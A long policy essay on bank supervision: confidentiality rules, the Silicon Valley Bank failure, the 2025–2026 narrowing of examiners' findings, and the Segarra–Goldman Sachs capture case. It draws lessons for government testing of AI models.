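The fullest disclosures come after a bank fails. If the failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the supervising agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, must investigate why the bank failed and how the agency supervised it. The inspector general then publishes a report, which usually sets out what examiners found and when, and recommends changes. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve also published its own review, which included confidential supervisory records.

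Such reviews show whether examiners missed a problem or found it and let it continue, which summaries of banking conditions cannot show. But they are written only after a bank fails. Nobody writes one when examiners were lenient and the bank survived by luck. Nobody writes one when examiners prevented a collapse either, so the published record may make supervision look worse than it is.

Congress gets more supervisory information than the public does. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, though in practice agencies treat a committee's request differently from an individual member's. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can inspect bank supervisors' records but generally may not name an open bank. Supervisors' regular reports describe the industry as a whole. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory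 Developments*, part of its June 2026 supervision report, covers policy changes such as ending the use of "reputation risk" in examinations.

### Proposals to loosen the rules

In 2025 Gannon and colleagues called on all three agencies to stop treating supervisory information as their property and to stop threatening banks with prosecution. In August 2026 the OCC proposed to remove the threat of prosecution from its rules and narrow its claim of ownership, though it could still refer an extreme case to prosecutors.

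The OCC would also let banks disclose confidential information without approval in six situations. The recipients would include affiliates and American service providers that sign confidentiality agreements (Orrick, *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information*, 2026). Potential merger partners and non-profit groups, including trade associations, would also qualify. The FDIC proposed similar freedom for banks in June and asked whether trade associations and law firms should be able to combine data from many banks to study how supervisors behave.

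The FDIC and OCC would both open records after 25 years, with exceptions. The OCC would normally release them when the public requests them, while the FDIC would let banks disclose them. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that the proposals would bring the three agencies' rules closer together but leave material differences. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) gave the public until 5 October to respond. The Federal Reserve has been reviewing its own rules, according to Bowman.

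Senator Bill Hagerty has urged the agencies to let banks share supervisory information confidentially with members of Congress, according to Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*. State regulators, through their association CSBS, have asked the FDIC to make sure that banks don't accidentally disclose state agencies' information.

These proposals would help banks more than the public. A trade association could collect examples of harsh treatment almost immediately and use them to lobby for gentler supervision, while a researcher looking for examples of lenient treatment might have to wait 25 years. Releasing anonymised findings to everyone after a few years would give both sides the same evidence.

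### Which reasons apply to AI

The fear of runs does not apply to AI testing. If customers leave after a bad test result, the developer loses revenue, but their leaving doesn't make the model more dangerous. Investors might withdraw too, and a small developer could fail, but this is an ordinary business risk. Governments routinely disclose defects in cars and medicines despite the cost to manufacturers.

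Publishing an AI finding can cause harm in another way. If testers release the prompts that made a model explain how to produce anthrax, other people can use them. Testers can withhold the details needed to repeat the attack and still tell the public that a model gave dangerous help, how serious the problem was and whether the developer fixed it.

Under the bank examination privilege, courts protect examiners' opinions but leave facts open to disclosure. This distinction would work badly for AI. Some facts about a dangerous capability need the strongest protection, while customers and legislators most need to know if the tester thinks the safeguards are inadequate.

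The argument that confidentiality encourages candour also applies to AI testing. It matters more while testing is voluntary, because a developer that fears publicity can stop providing early access. But this is partly a reason to give testers legal powers, since testers who could demand the relevant records would have less need to promise confidentiality in return for cooperation.

Trade secrets are another good reason for confidentiality, because a competitor could profit from details of how a model was trained. American law already provides some protection. Exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act cover confidential commercial information and classified material, although Exemption 8 doesn't apply to CAISI's tests because CAISI doesn't supervise financial institutions. The criminal law on disclosing trade secrets applies to CAISI's federal employees as well as to bank examiners.

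Legal protection does not stop hackers, who gained access to OCC officials' emails in a breach disclosed in 2025. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that in July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material and make more use of on-site review. They also promised to tell banks about breaches within 72 hours. But Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce this promise, while banks are legally required to report serious incidents to regulators within 36 hours. AI testers have an even stronger reason to work on site, because a thief could use a list of working attacks immediately.

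AI testing also lacks the rule that findings belong to the examiner. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how government testers helped improve their safeguards. These accounts are useful, but a developer that controls publication can describe the flaws it fixed and leave out the ones it didn't. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by forbidding banks to publish any ratings. Bad findings about an AI model can't start a bank run, so the tester could instead publish a short conclusion about every model it examines, favourable or not. It could release the details of an attack once a fix works, and withhold instructions for making weapons as long as they remain dangerous.

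## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: findings that were made and not enforced

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank, including the ratings and the dates of the findings. Examiners had seen many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them.

### The ladder of supervisory action

American bank supervisors respond to problems in steps of increasing severity. At the Federal Reserve they are:

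| Step | What happens | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | The bank must correct a problem in the normal course of business | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | The bank's board must deal with a serious problem at once | No |
| Rating downgrade | Examiners lower the bank's score, which can hold up its applications to expand | No |
| Informal action, such as a memorandum of understanding | The bank signs a private commitment to make specific repairs | No |
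| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine | The agency takes a step that it can enforce in law | Usually |
| Removal or closure | The agency removes a director or officer, or the authority that chartered the bank closes it | Yes |

Supervisors can skip steps, and they can also stay on the same one for years.

The 1-to-5 ratings that examiners give banks are called CAMELS, after the six subjects they cover: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay customers cash when they want it) and sensitivity to market risk, which includes the risk of losses when interest rates change. A 2 means satisfactory, a 3 less than satisfactory, a 4 deficient and a 5 critically deficient. Examiners also give the bank a composite score, using their judgment rather than averaging the six ratings.

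Enforcement depends on a bank's composite score. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve generally takes informal action against a bank with a score of 3 and formal action against one with a 4 or 5. A bank with a 2 can therefore have many findings and still be far from facing a formal order.

### What examiners found, and when

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that backed them. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley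 Bank* (2023). Most depositors therefore had reason to withdraw their money if they noticed the bonds losing value.

From 2017 to 2021, examiners rated the bank 2 in every category except liquidity, which they rated 1. During those years SVB repeatedly broke its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve found that in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed that risk, but issued only advisories and spoken comments until November 2022.

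In February 2021 SVB became large enough to join a group of banks that the Federal Reserve supervises more strictly. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which was responsible for supervising SVB, formed a new, larger team. In November 2021 that team issued six findings on liquidity, including two Matters Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIAs). The six findings covered the bank's tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage, its plan for emergency funding and how it sorted depositors by how likely they were to leave.

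That autumn, the team also considered rating the parent company's governance deficient. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided the evidence was not yet strong enough, because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier. They put off the new ratings until August 2022.

In April 2022 SVB dealt with a breach of its limit on interest-rate risk by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. In May examiners criticised the board, the risk-management programme and the internal auditors in three "matters requiring immediate attention" (MRIAs). From July the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, and its managers switched to less conservative assumptions. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". The Federal Reserve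 later concluded that the shortfall had broken a regulation and should have led to an MRIA.

Examiners first downgraded the bank in August 2022, lowering its composite and management scores from 2 to 3 and its liquidity score from 1 to 2, a rating that still meant satisfactory. In November they issued their first matter requiring attention (MRA) on interest-rate risk, after finding the bank's models unreliable. They also planned to lower its score for market risk, but the bank failed before they did.

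By then SVB had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were Matters Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIAs). In the full list published by the Federal Reserve, 13 findings concern computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concern liquidity and one concerns interest-rate risk. The oldest dated from June 2019.

The GAO checked 16 of the findings and concluded that examiners had clearly explained the necessary corrections in every one. But the Federal Reserve found that SVB's board often treated findings as a compliance exercise, and that senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits with no measure of risk.

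In August 2022 supervisors rated the parent company's governance "deficient", which created a presumption that they would take informal action. They began drafting a memorandum of understanding covering the board, liquidity, internal audit and other subjects. Officials in San Francisco, two departments in Washington and the California state regulator all had to review it, and the supervisors also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything. After more than seven months they still had only a draft, and the version cited in the Federal Reserve's review is dated 10 March 2023, the day California closed the bank.

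Supervisors were still aware of the danger during those months. In December 2022 the San Francisco team warned senior officials that clients had already moved out $49 billion that year. In mid-February 2023 a briefing for the Board of Governors in Washington named SVB as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, and on 10 March they asked for a further $100 billion. In May 2023 the FDIC estimated that the bank's failure had cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion.

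A memorandum signed in the autumn of 2022 might not have saved the bank, because SVB already owned the bonds and rates had already risen. But it could have pushed SVB to raise capital or arrange emergency funding before depositors panicked. Firm action on interest-rate risk in 2020 or 2021, while the bank was still buying the bonds, would probably have helped much more.

### Why the automatic triggers did not fire

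In 1991, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress tried to make some supervisory action automatic by passing a law on "prompt corrective action" (12 U.S.C. § 1831o). The law sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' stake that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. The lower a bank's category, the more severe the restrictions its supervisor must impose. A bank in the lowest category normally faces closure or a government takeover within 90 days.

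SVB never dropped out of the top category. Accounting rules allow a bank to value a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. SVB's parent disclosed in its annual report that the bank's bonds of this kind had lost about $15 billion in market value. Those losses were almost as large as the $15.5 billion of equity SVB reported at the end of 2022, but they didn't reduce its reported capital.

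Some of SVB's other bonds, which it was free to sell, had also lost value. Under the rules in force before 2019, the parent company would have had to subtract those losses from its regulatory capital. This would have lowered its capital by $1.9 billion, which was too little to trigger the law.

The GAO wants Congress to consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. Congress had already told the Federal Reserve in 2010 to set similar standards for early intervention at large bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

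Federal Reserve officials told the GAO that fixed criteria could limit examiners' discretion when new risks appear. The GAO replied by citing a Bank for International Settlements report. According to the report, rules can miss the risks of an unusual business, but they guarantee a minimum level of action.

SVB supports the GAO's case for triggers, but it also shows how a bank or its supervisor can weaken one. The bank's failed liquidity tests were an obvious candidate for a trigger, and supervisors could have acted on them as a breach of regulation. Instead, supervisors accepted a milder description of the problem, while the bank changed the assumptions behind its tests. If the release of an AI model depends on a test score, the developer will have to be prevented from changing the test's assumptions in the same way.

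### Weaker rules, slow decisions or the wrong subject

The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, put part of the blame on looser rules. Congress passed a law in 2018 that eased requirements for medium-sized banks, and the Federal Reserve rewrote its own rules the following year. The Federal Reserve also raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion of assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years. Under the earlier liquidity rule, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and would have had to respond.

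The reviewers accepted that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. Under the old rules, SVB would have faced the Federal Reserve's stress test sooner, but the 2022 test assumed very low interest rates, so it would not have exposed the bank's main weakness.

The change in attitude may have mattered more than the change in the rules. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although nobody had issued a formal policy requiring either. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. This kind of political influence is hard to guard against because appointed leaders can discourage a finding without mentioning the bank.

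But supervisors were slow to act long before 2018. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a 2009 review for the New York Fed criticised delays caused by a "consensus-driven culture". In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general looked at 35 bank failures and found that examiners had often identified the main risks but acted too late. At SVB, supervisors again wanted agreement and what the reviewers called "ironclad" assessments before they acted.

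The Federal Reserve's structure encouraged this. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority over SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. The same staff graded the San Francisco Fed's performance as a supervisor, which gave the San Francisco Fed a reason to avoid disagreeing with them openly. They rated its supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022.

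Others argue that examiners were active enough but focused on the wrong things. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness compared their work to management consulting and said supervisors should direct their existing powers at core financial risks instead of simply becoming tougher. The inspector general also found that supervisors of large banks tended to focus on risk-management processes, and that they should have looked harder at what rising interest rates would do to SVB's bonds.

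The list of findings supports this view up to a point. Examiners made 13 findings about technology and only one about interest rates, although the bank failed because of its bonds and its depositors. But in November 2021, 16 months before the run, they also made six findings about liquidity, which was the right subject, and all six were still open when the bank closed. Misplaced attention explains why examiners were late to see the interest-rate risk, but not why the liquidity findings stayed open. The old habit of waiting for agreement seems a better explanation for that.

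The people interpreting the failure also have reputations at stake. Barr had led supervision for almost eight months when SVB collapsed, and his review criticised policies that predated him. Michelle Bowman, who now holds his post, voted for the 2019 rules and emphasises that supervisors' attention was misplaced. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces a new study by an outside firm, Starling, on the grounds that Barr's review was internal, hurried and limited in scope.

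No explanation excuses the bank's managers, who had the information and the authority to reduce its risks. Yet three years after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve had still not held SVB's executives accountable, according to critics in a letter to Bowman that the Senate Banking Committee published (2026).

### Does supervision change what banks do?

SVB is a single case, and nobody can know how it would have behaved under firmer supervision. Economists have looked for situations where similar banks received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their risks.

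*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, studies a drop in the supervision of savings banks, or thrifts. In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only about a quarter of the supervisory staff moved with it, and the number of examinations fell by about a third over the next year. The thrifts still had to follow the same rules. Compared with thrifts elsewhere, these thrifts grew faster and put more money into risky assets, and more of them eventually failed.

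Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and damaged the region's economy, so the failures alone would prove little. The change in the thrifts' behaviour is better evidence because it began before prices collapsed.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser studied the effect of extra supervision on banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts gives extra attention to its largest banks, so a bank among the five largest in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size in another. They used records of examiners' hours to confirm that top-five banks received more attention than their size and risk would explain, then compared these banks with similar ones outside the top five.

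The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits, although banks often argue that close supervision holds them back. These findings depend on how well the economists matched the banks, because a district's largest banks may differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

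The hours examiners were scheduled to spend on SVB fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. The two studies suggest that this reduction would have made the bank more willing to take risks. They can't settle the argument about what examiners should look at, because they measured how much supervision banks received, not what examiners found.

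### Narrowing the findings, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 all three agencies have told examiners to concentrate on threats to a bank's finances. In new principles published in November of that year, the Federal Reserve (2025) told its examiners not to "become distracted" by giving too much attention to processes, procedures and documentation, as Sweet (2025) reported for the Associated Press. For lesser problems, examiners can now make "supervisory observations", which do not bind the bank. The Federal Reserve had abolished these in 2013, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025).

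An April 2026 memo to staff, by Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, replaced the first version and went further. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), highlights three changes:

- Enforcement against an unsafe practice now requires "an abnormally high probability of abnormal harm".
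- If a bank finds a problem itself, examiners should normally treat it as an observation, even if it would otherwise justify an MRA or enforcement.
- Examiners should ordinarily rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm repairs.

The OCC and the FDIC put similar limits into a binding regulation, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November 2026. Under the new definition, as described in Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), an unsafe or unsound practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also have already caused material financial harm, or be likely to harm the bank materially or threaten the insurance fund if it continues.

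The same regulation sets a uniform standard for MRAs. Examiners will have to connect each finding to objective facts and a material financial risk, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site. The FDIC is reviewing its older findings and will either convert them into MRAs or close them. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the regulation, so a future vice chair could reverse the Fed's guidance more easily.

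Supporters cite SVB as the reason for these changes. Bowman, in *Modernizing financial regulation*, argues that dozens of open findings did not make the bank's supervision effective, and that "more findings do not equal better supervision". A long list can hide the most urgent item. The OCC (2026) adds that a definition gives banks more certainty about what supervisors can punish. Banking trade groups welcomed the Federal Reserve's principles. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, writes that the joint rule gives banks more responsibility for managing risks themselves.

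Barr, who remained on the Federal Reserve's board, warned against narrowing supervision, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025). His concern is reasonable, because poor management often becomes visible before it causes losses. In November 2021 SVB was highly profitable, its deposits were growing rapidly and its liquidity score was still a 1. Under the new standards, an examiner criticising the design of its liquidity tests would have had to connect that weakness to a material financial risk. Relying on the bank's auditors to confirm repairs would also have been unwise, since examiners found in 2022 that SVB's internal audit was not fully effective.

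The reforms might still have helped with interest-rate risk if examiners had spent less time on computer systems and more on the bonds. But the reforms also raise the standard of proof, and staff had told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that a higher standard of proof was one reason they acted too slowly on SVB.

The GAO asked the Federal Reserve to adopt clear, measurable criteria for escalating findings that banks had not corrected. The FDIC had already changed its procedures in August 2023 to make examiners consider enforcement if a bank had not corrected a serious finding by the end of an examination cycle. Examiners who decided against enforcement had to explain why in writing.

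## The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs: independence from the examined firm

Examiners documented many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, but the Federal Reserve was slow to act on them. A finding can also be weakened earlier, while examiners and their superiors are still arguing over what it should say. Outsiders almost never hear these arguments because supervisors keep them confidential. Some became public in 2014, after Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, disclosed that she had secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues and with Goldman Sachs, the bank she was examining.

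The New York Fed supervises more of the biggest firms than any other regional Reserve Bank. In 2017 it supervised nine of the 13 firms in the Federal Reserve's programme for the largest institutions, according to the GAO.

### David Beim's report, 2009

In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, hired David Beim to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker. Beim (2014) recalled in Senate testimony that the project concerned systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, Dudley let him question anyone about anything on condition that the results stayed secret.

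In his report, Beim put much of the blame on the New York Fed's culture. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and managers sought agreement at every level, which weakened findings. Some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks". One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

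Beim also described a rift among the staff. Relationship managers worked inside a bank and dealt with its executives every day, while risk specialists came in to examine a particular subject. The specialists complained that relationship managers acted as gatekeepers. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes a passage saying that examiners stationed in banks often believed "a non-confrontational style" helped them do their jobs.

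Beim recommended hiring experts who would challenge the prevailing view, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities", and grading employees on their "willingness to contradict me". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* that he had treated capture as merely a management problem. The objection has some force, since Beim was relying on senior managers to reward the dissent they had been discouraging.

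Beim gave Dudley a draft of the report and never heard from him about it again. The New York Fed maintains that it built Beim's recommendations into a reorganisation that began in 2011. The report became public only because a commission investigating the financial crisis released it that year, among hundreds of other documents.

### Segarra's examination of Goldman Sachs

The reorganisation stationed risk specialists inside the banks. Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, joined on 31 October 2011 and went to Goldman. She answered to a specialist manager, Johnathon Kim, and to Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at the bank. Silva had helped Beim with his inquiry and had been chief of staff to the New York Fed's previous president, but he had never worked as an examiner.

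Segarra's main job was to establish whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest as of 1 November 2011. A bank has such a conflict when, for example, it advises a company on its sale while owning part of the buyer. She assessed Goldman against SR 08-08, a 2008 Federal Reserve letter on how large banks should manage compliance across the whole firm.

In December a Goldman executive told examiners that there was "no one policy per se" on conflicts of interest. Segarra asked for each division's policy and got the documents only after a second request, in March. Two divisions had written their first policies in December 2011, after the date she was examining. In April the executive in charge of conflicts told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Segarra's fellow specialists at other banks agreed that Goldman's policies fell short.

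In May, a colleague on Silva's team pointed out that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva wrote to Segarra that the section seemed to define conflicts, prohibit them and tell employees what to do. Segarra thought it fell far short of what the guidance described. ProPublica showed the code to two compliance experts who had worked as examiners, and both agreed with her.

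On 15 May Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, tried to change Segarra's mind in a 40-minute meeting. Silva suggested saying that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" but had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, but offered to go through the evidence with anyone and said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her conclusion. Silva fired her on 23 May, telling her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

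The disagreement was narrower than it sounds, because both versions would have criticised Goldman. Silva also had a practical point: Goldman could have answered a finding of "no policy" by pointing to its own web page. But he wanted Segarra to change her conclusion before she submitted it, which would have left no sign in the formal finding that the examiner who did the work disagreed.

### What else the recordings caught

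Segarra recorded about 46 hours of conversation. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014, including discussions of a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander.

Goldman told its examiners about the deal on a Friday afternoon in January 2012 and closed it that Sunday. Santander would transfer some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. This reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva put the fee at $40 million. He thought the deal was "legal but shady", since it made Santander look healthier than it might be. The New York Fed's general counsel warned him not to assert powers the New York Fed didn't have.

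After a meeting with Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that wouldn't require Goldman to do anything. The recordings don't show whether anyone sent it. Segarra pointed out that Goldman might have skipped anti-money-laundering checks, which could have given the team a stronger case, but her colleagues ignored her.

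The lawyer's warning is weak evidence of capture, because a supervisor should not block a lawful deal merely because its staff dislike it. The examiner's worry is stronger evidence. Goldman was already legally required to answer the New York Fed's questions, so the team had little need to be gentle with the firm to get its cooperation.

### The denial and the lawsuit

In a statement on the day the recordings appeared, the New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations about its integrity. It said that it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and that senior staff had taken her concerns about Goldman seriously. It also noted that she had no previous experience as an examiner and had demanded $7 million to settle. The New York Fed could not give a fuller account because of the pending appeal and the confidentiality of supervision. Goldman told ProPublica that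 it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra had applied to work there three times.

Some colleagues did find her abrasive, and on the recordings she interrupts her bosses. Another colleague called her "a breath of fresh air". In February 2012 Kim praised her work but told her that people thought she had "sharper elbows". He also advised her to say "definitely" only when there was a consensus, although Beim had asked the New York Fed to hire people who wouldn't wait for one.

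It is hard to tell whether she lost her job over her finding or her manner, partly because her managers treated her insistence on her own conclusion as a performance problem. Journalists also chose the published excerpts, which are a small part of the 46 hours of recordings.

The courts did not settle the dispute either. Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013 under 12 U.S.C. § 1831j, which protects employees of banking agencies who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The New York Fed asked Judge Ronnie Abrams to seal parts of the file. Bernstein reported in *Documents to Remain Open in Examiner's Lawsuit Against Fed* that she refused because the complaint was already on the internet.

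Abrams dismissed the suit in April 2014. She reasoned in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014) that the law protects people who report a possible violation of a "law or regulation", and SR 08-08 was only advice. The law also covers reports of gross mismanagement and abuse of authority, but Segarra had not plausibly claimed that she was fired for reporting those. Refusing to change a finding was not protected either, because the law protects the act of providing information. Abrams expressed no view on whether Goldman had complied with the guidance.

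The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), ruling that Segarra could not sue the three managers as individuals. A companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), rejected her claim against the New York Fed itself.

On Abrams's reading, the law gives examiners more protection when they report a breach of regulations than when they judge a bank against guidance and general standards of prudence, which is much of their work. AI testers have even fewer binding standards to cite, so a law meant to protect them would have to cover any finding they make in good faith, whether or not the developer has broken a rule.

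### How examiners lose their independence

The GAO reviewed the academic literature on capture for its 2017 report on the Federal Reserve. Several of the mechanisms the report describes were present, or at least alleged, at Goldman.

The hope of a job at the examined firm is the most familiar threat to an examiner's independence. Goldman evidently thought Segarra's applications to work there counted against her, but they don't seem to have made her lenient, since she reached the harshest conclusion of anyone on the team.

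Social ties can make examiners more lenient even when they want nothing from the bank. Beim told ProPublica that people naturally want to get on with those they see every day, and that this can turn into capture. Such capture is difficult to police because the examiner may sincerely find the bank's explanations convincing.

Relying on the firm for information makes the problem worse. Examiners can demand any document, but they have to know what to ask for, and the bank's staff usually know more about its business than the examiners do. The examiner who wanted to go easy on Goldman over Santander was trying to protect a source of information. AI testers who rely on voluntary access have even more reason than bank examiners to think this way.

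Even when the examiner on site is entirely independent, superiors can soften a finding, perhaps to avoid a fight with the bank or to get everyone to agree. Their review also has a legitimate purpose, and the New York Fed described its own version as a "checks and balances" process. Outsiders can't tell whether a superior corrected an overstated finding or protected the bank unless someone keeps both versions of the finding.

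### What studies of examiners found

Segarra's case shows how pressure on an examiner can work, but not how common it is. Economists have tried to measure leniency across many banks and find out whether job prospects cause it.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Under a rotation that Congress introduced in 1994 to reduce paperwork, the two groups take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so neither group systematically gets the weaker banks, and a lasting difference in their ratings of the same bank reflects a difference between the examiners. The state-chartered banks in the study made up about 80 per cent of American commercial banks by number and 38 per cent by assets.

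Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often. The gap was largest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgment. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government's crisis aid.

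State examiners were softer mainly because they cared about the local economy. Local unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor the economists tested, and a shortage of money and skilled staff explained some of the rest. The economists found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they counted the revolving door between agencies and banks as a form of corruption.

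That last result comes from comparing state and federal examiners, so it would miss any influence that the prospect of a bank job had on both equally. State regulators also complained that some of the economists worked for the Federal Reserve, whose examiners were tougher in the study. In 2013 the economists wrote that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but in the abstract of the published version (2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

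The finding about local economies matters for AI because it involves no misconduct. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, and a tester who wants that industry to do well could be lenient without hoping for a job at the company being tested. The study's design suggests comparing the conclusions of two governments that test the same model. A consistent gap would be a warning about one of them, provided they test similar versions and record their conclusions in a comparable form.

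Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked at careers directly, using public CVs of federal and state regulators, according to the Hoover Institution. They tested two accounts of why banks hire regulators:

- On the "quid pro quo" account, a regulator goes easy on banks and later collects a job as the reward. More regulators should then leave for banks when enforcement is lax.
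- On the "regulatory schooling" account, banks pay for knowledge of complicated rules. That knowledge is worth most when enforcement is strict, so more regulators should leave then.

More people moved in both directions between regulation and the private sector when enforcement was intense, though significantly fewer left regulation than joined it. This pattern better fits the idea that regulators gain expertise banks value than the idea that they go easy on banks in return for jobs. Regulators also left in greater numbers during booms, and their stays became shorter over time, especially among the better educated.

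This evidence is also limited, because statewide totals can't show whether a particular examiner spared a particular bank. Schooling can also do some harm, because someone who expects to sell expertise in complicated rules has little reason to keep them simple. Losing staff in booms is a problem whatever their motive for leaving, because good years are often when banks take on the risks that later cause them to fail. An AI testing body recruiting during an AI boom faces the same difficulty.

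A third study, *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017), followed executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015, including former staff of the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 per cent. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its shares beat the rest of the industry that day by an average of 0.6 per cent, or 0.8 per cent if the hire was a board member or one of the three most senior executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain.

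Investors evidently think former regulators are valuable, but a firm would gain from their expertise as well as from favours, so a rise in its share price is consistent with a benign view of the revolving door. The three studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. They make crude job-for-leniency deals look unlikely as the main cause of soft supervision, but they don't rule out such deals at individual banks.

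A more direct test would compare each examiner's findings at a bank with those of colleagues and check whether the bank hired the more lenient examiners. This would require confidential examination records and good career data. In 2017 the GAO found that the Federal Reserve was not systematically collecting the career data.

### Safeguards, and what each one costs

Agencies rotate examiners to keep them from forming lasting friendships with the staff of the firms they examine. The New York Fed usually moves them every few years. The case of Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for rotation, since a new team there soon found problems that the old one had tolerated, although the new team was also larger and applied stricter standards. But a newcomer to a complicated firm has to rely on the firm's own staff to explain it, so moving examiners too often replaces social ties with dependence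 on the firm for information. Rotating AI testers loses less knowledge, because models change so quickly that what a tester learned about one last year may be of little use.

Under 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k), a senior examiner who had continuing, broad responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in government may not take paid work from that bank, or the company that controls it, for a year after leaving. The penalty is an industry ban of up to five years, a fine, or both. The examiner can still join a rival bank immediately, and the law doesn't restrict junior examiners. The Federal Reserve told the GAO in 2018 that it had extended its restrictions to more of its senior examiners. By 2024 it was recording where departing supervisors of the largest firms went, though they don't have to disclose their new employer.

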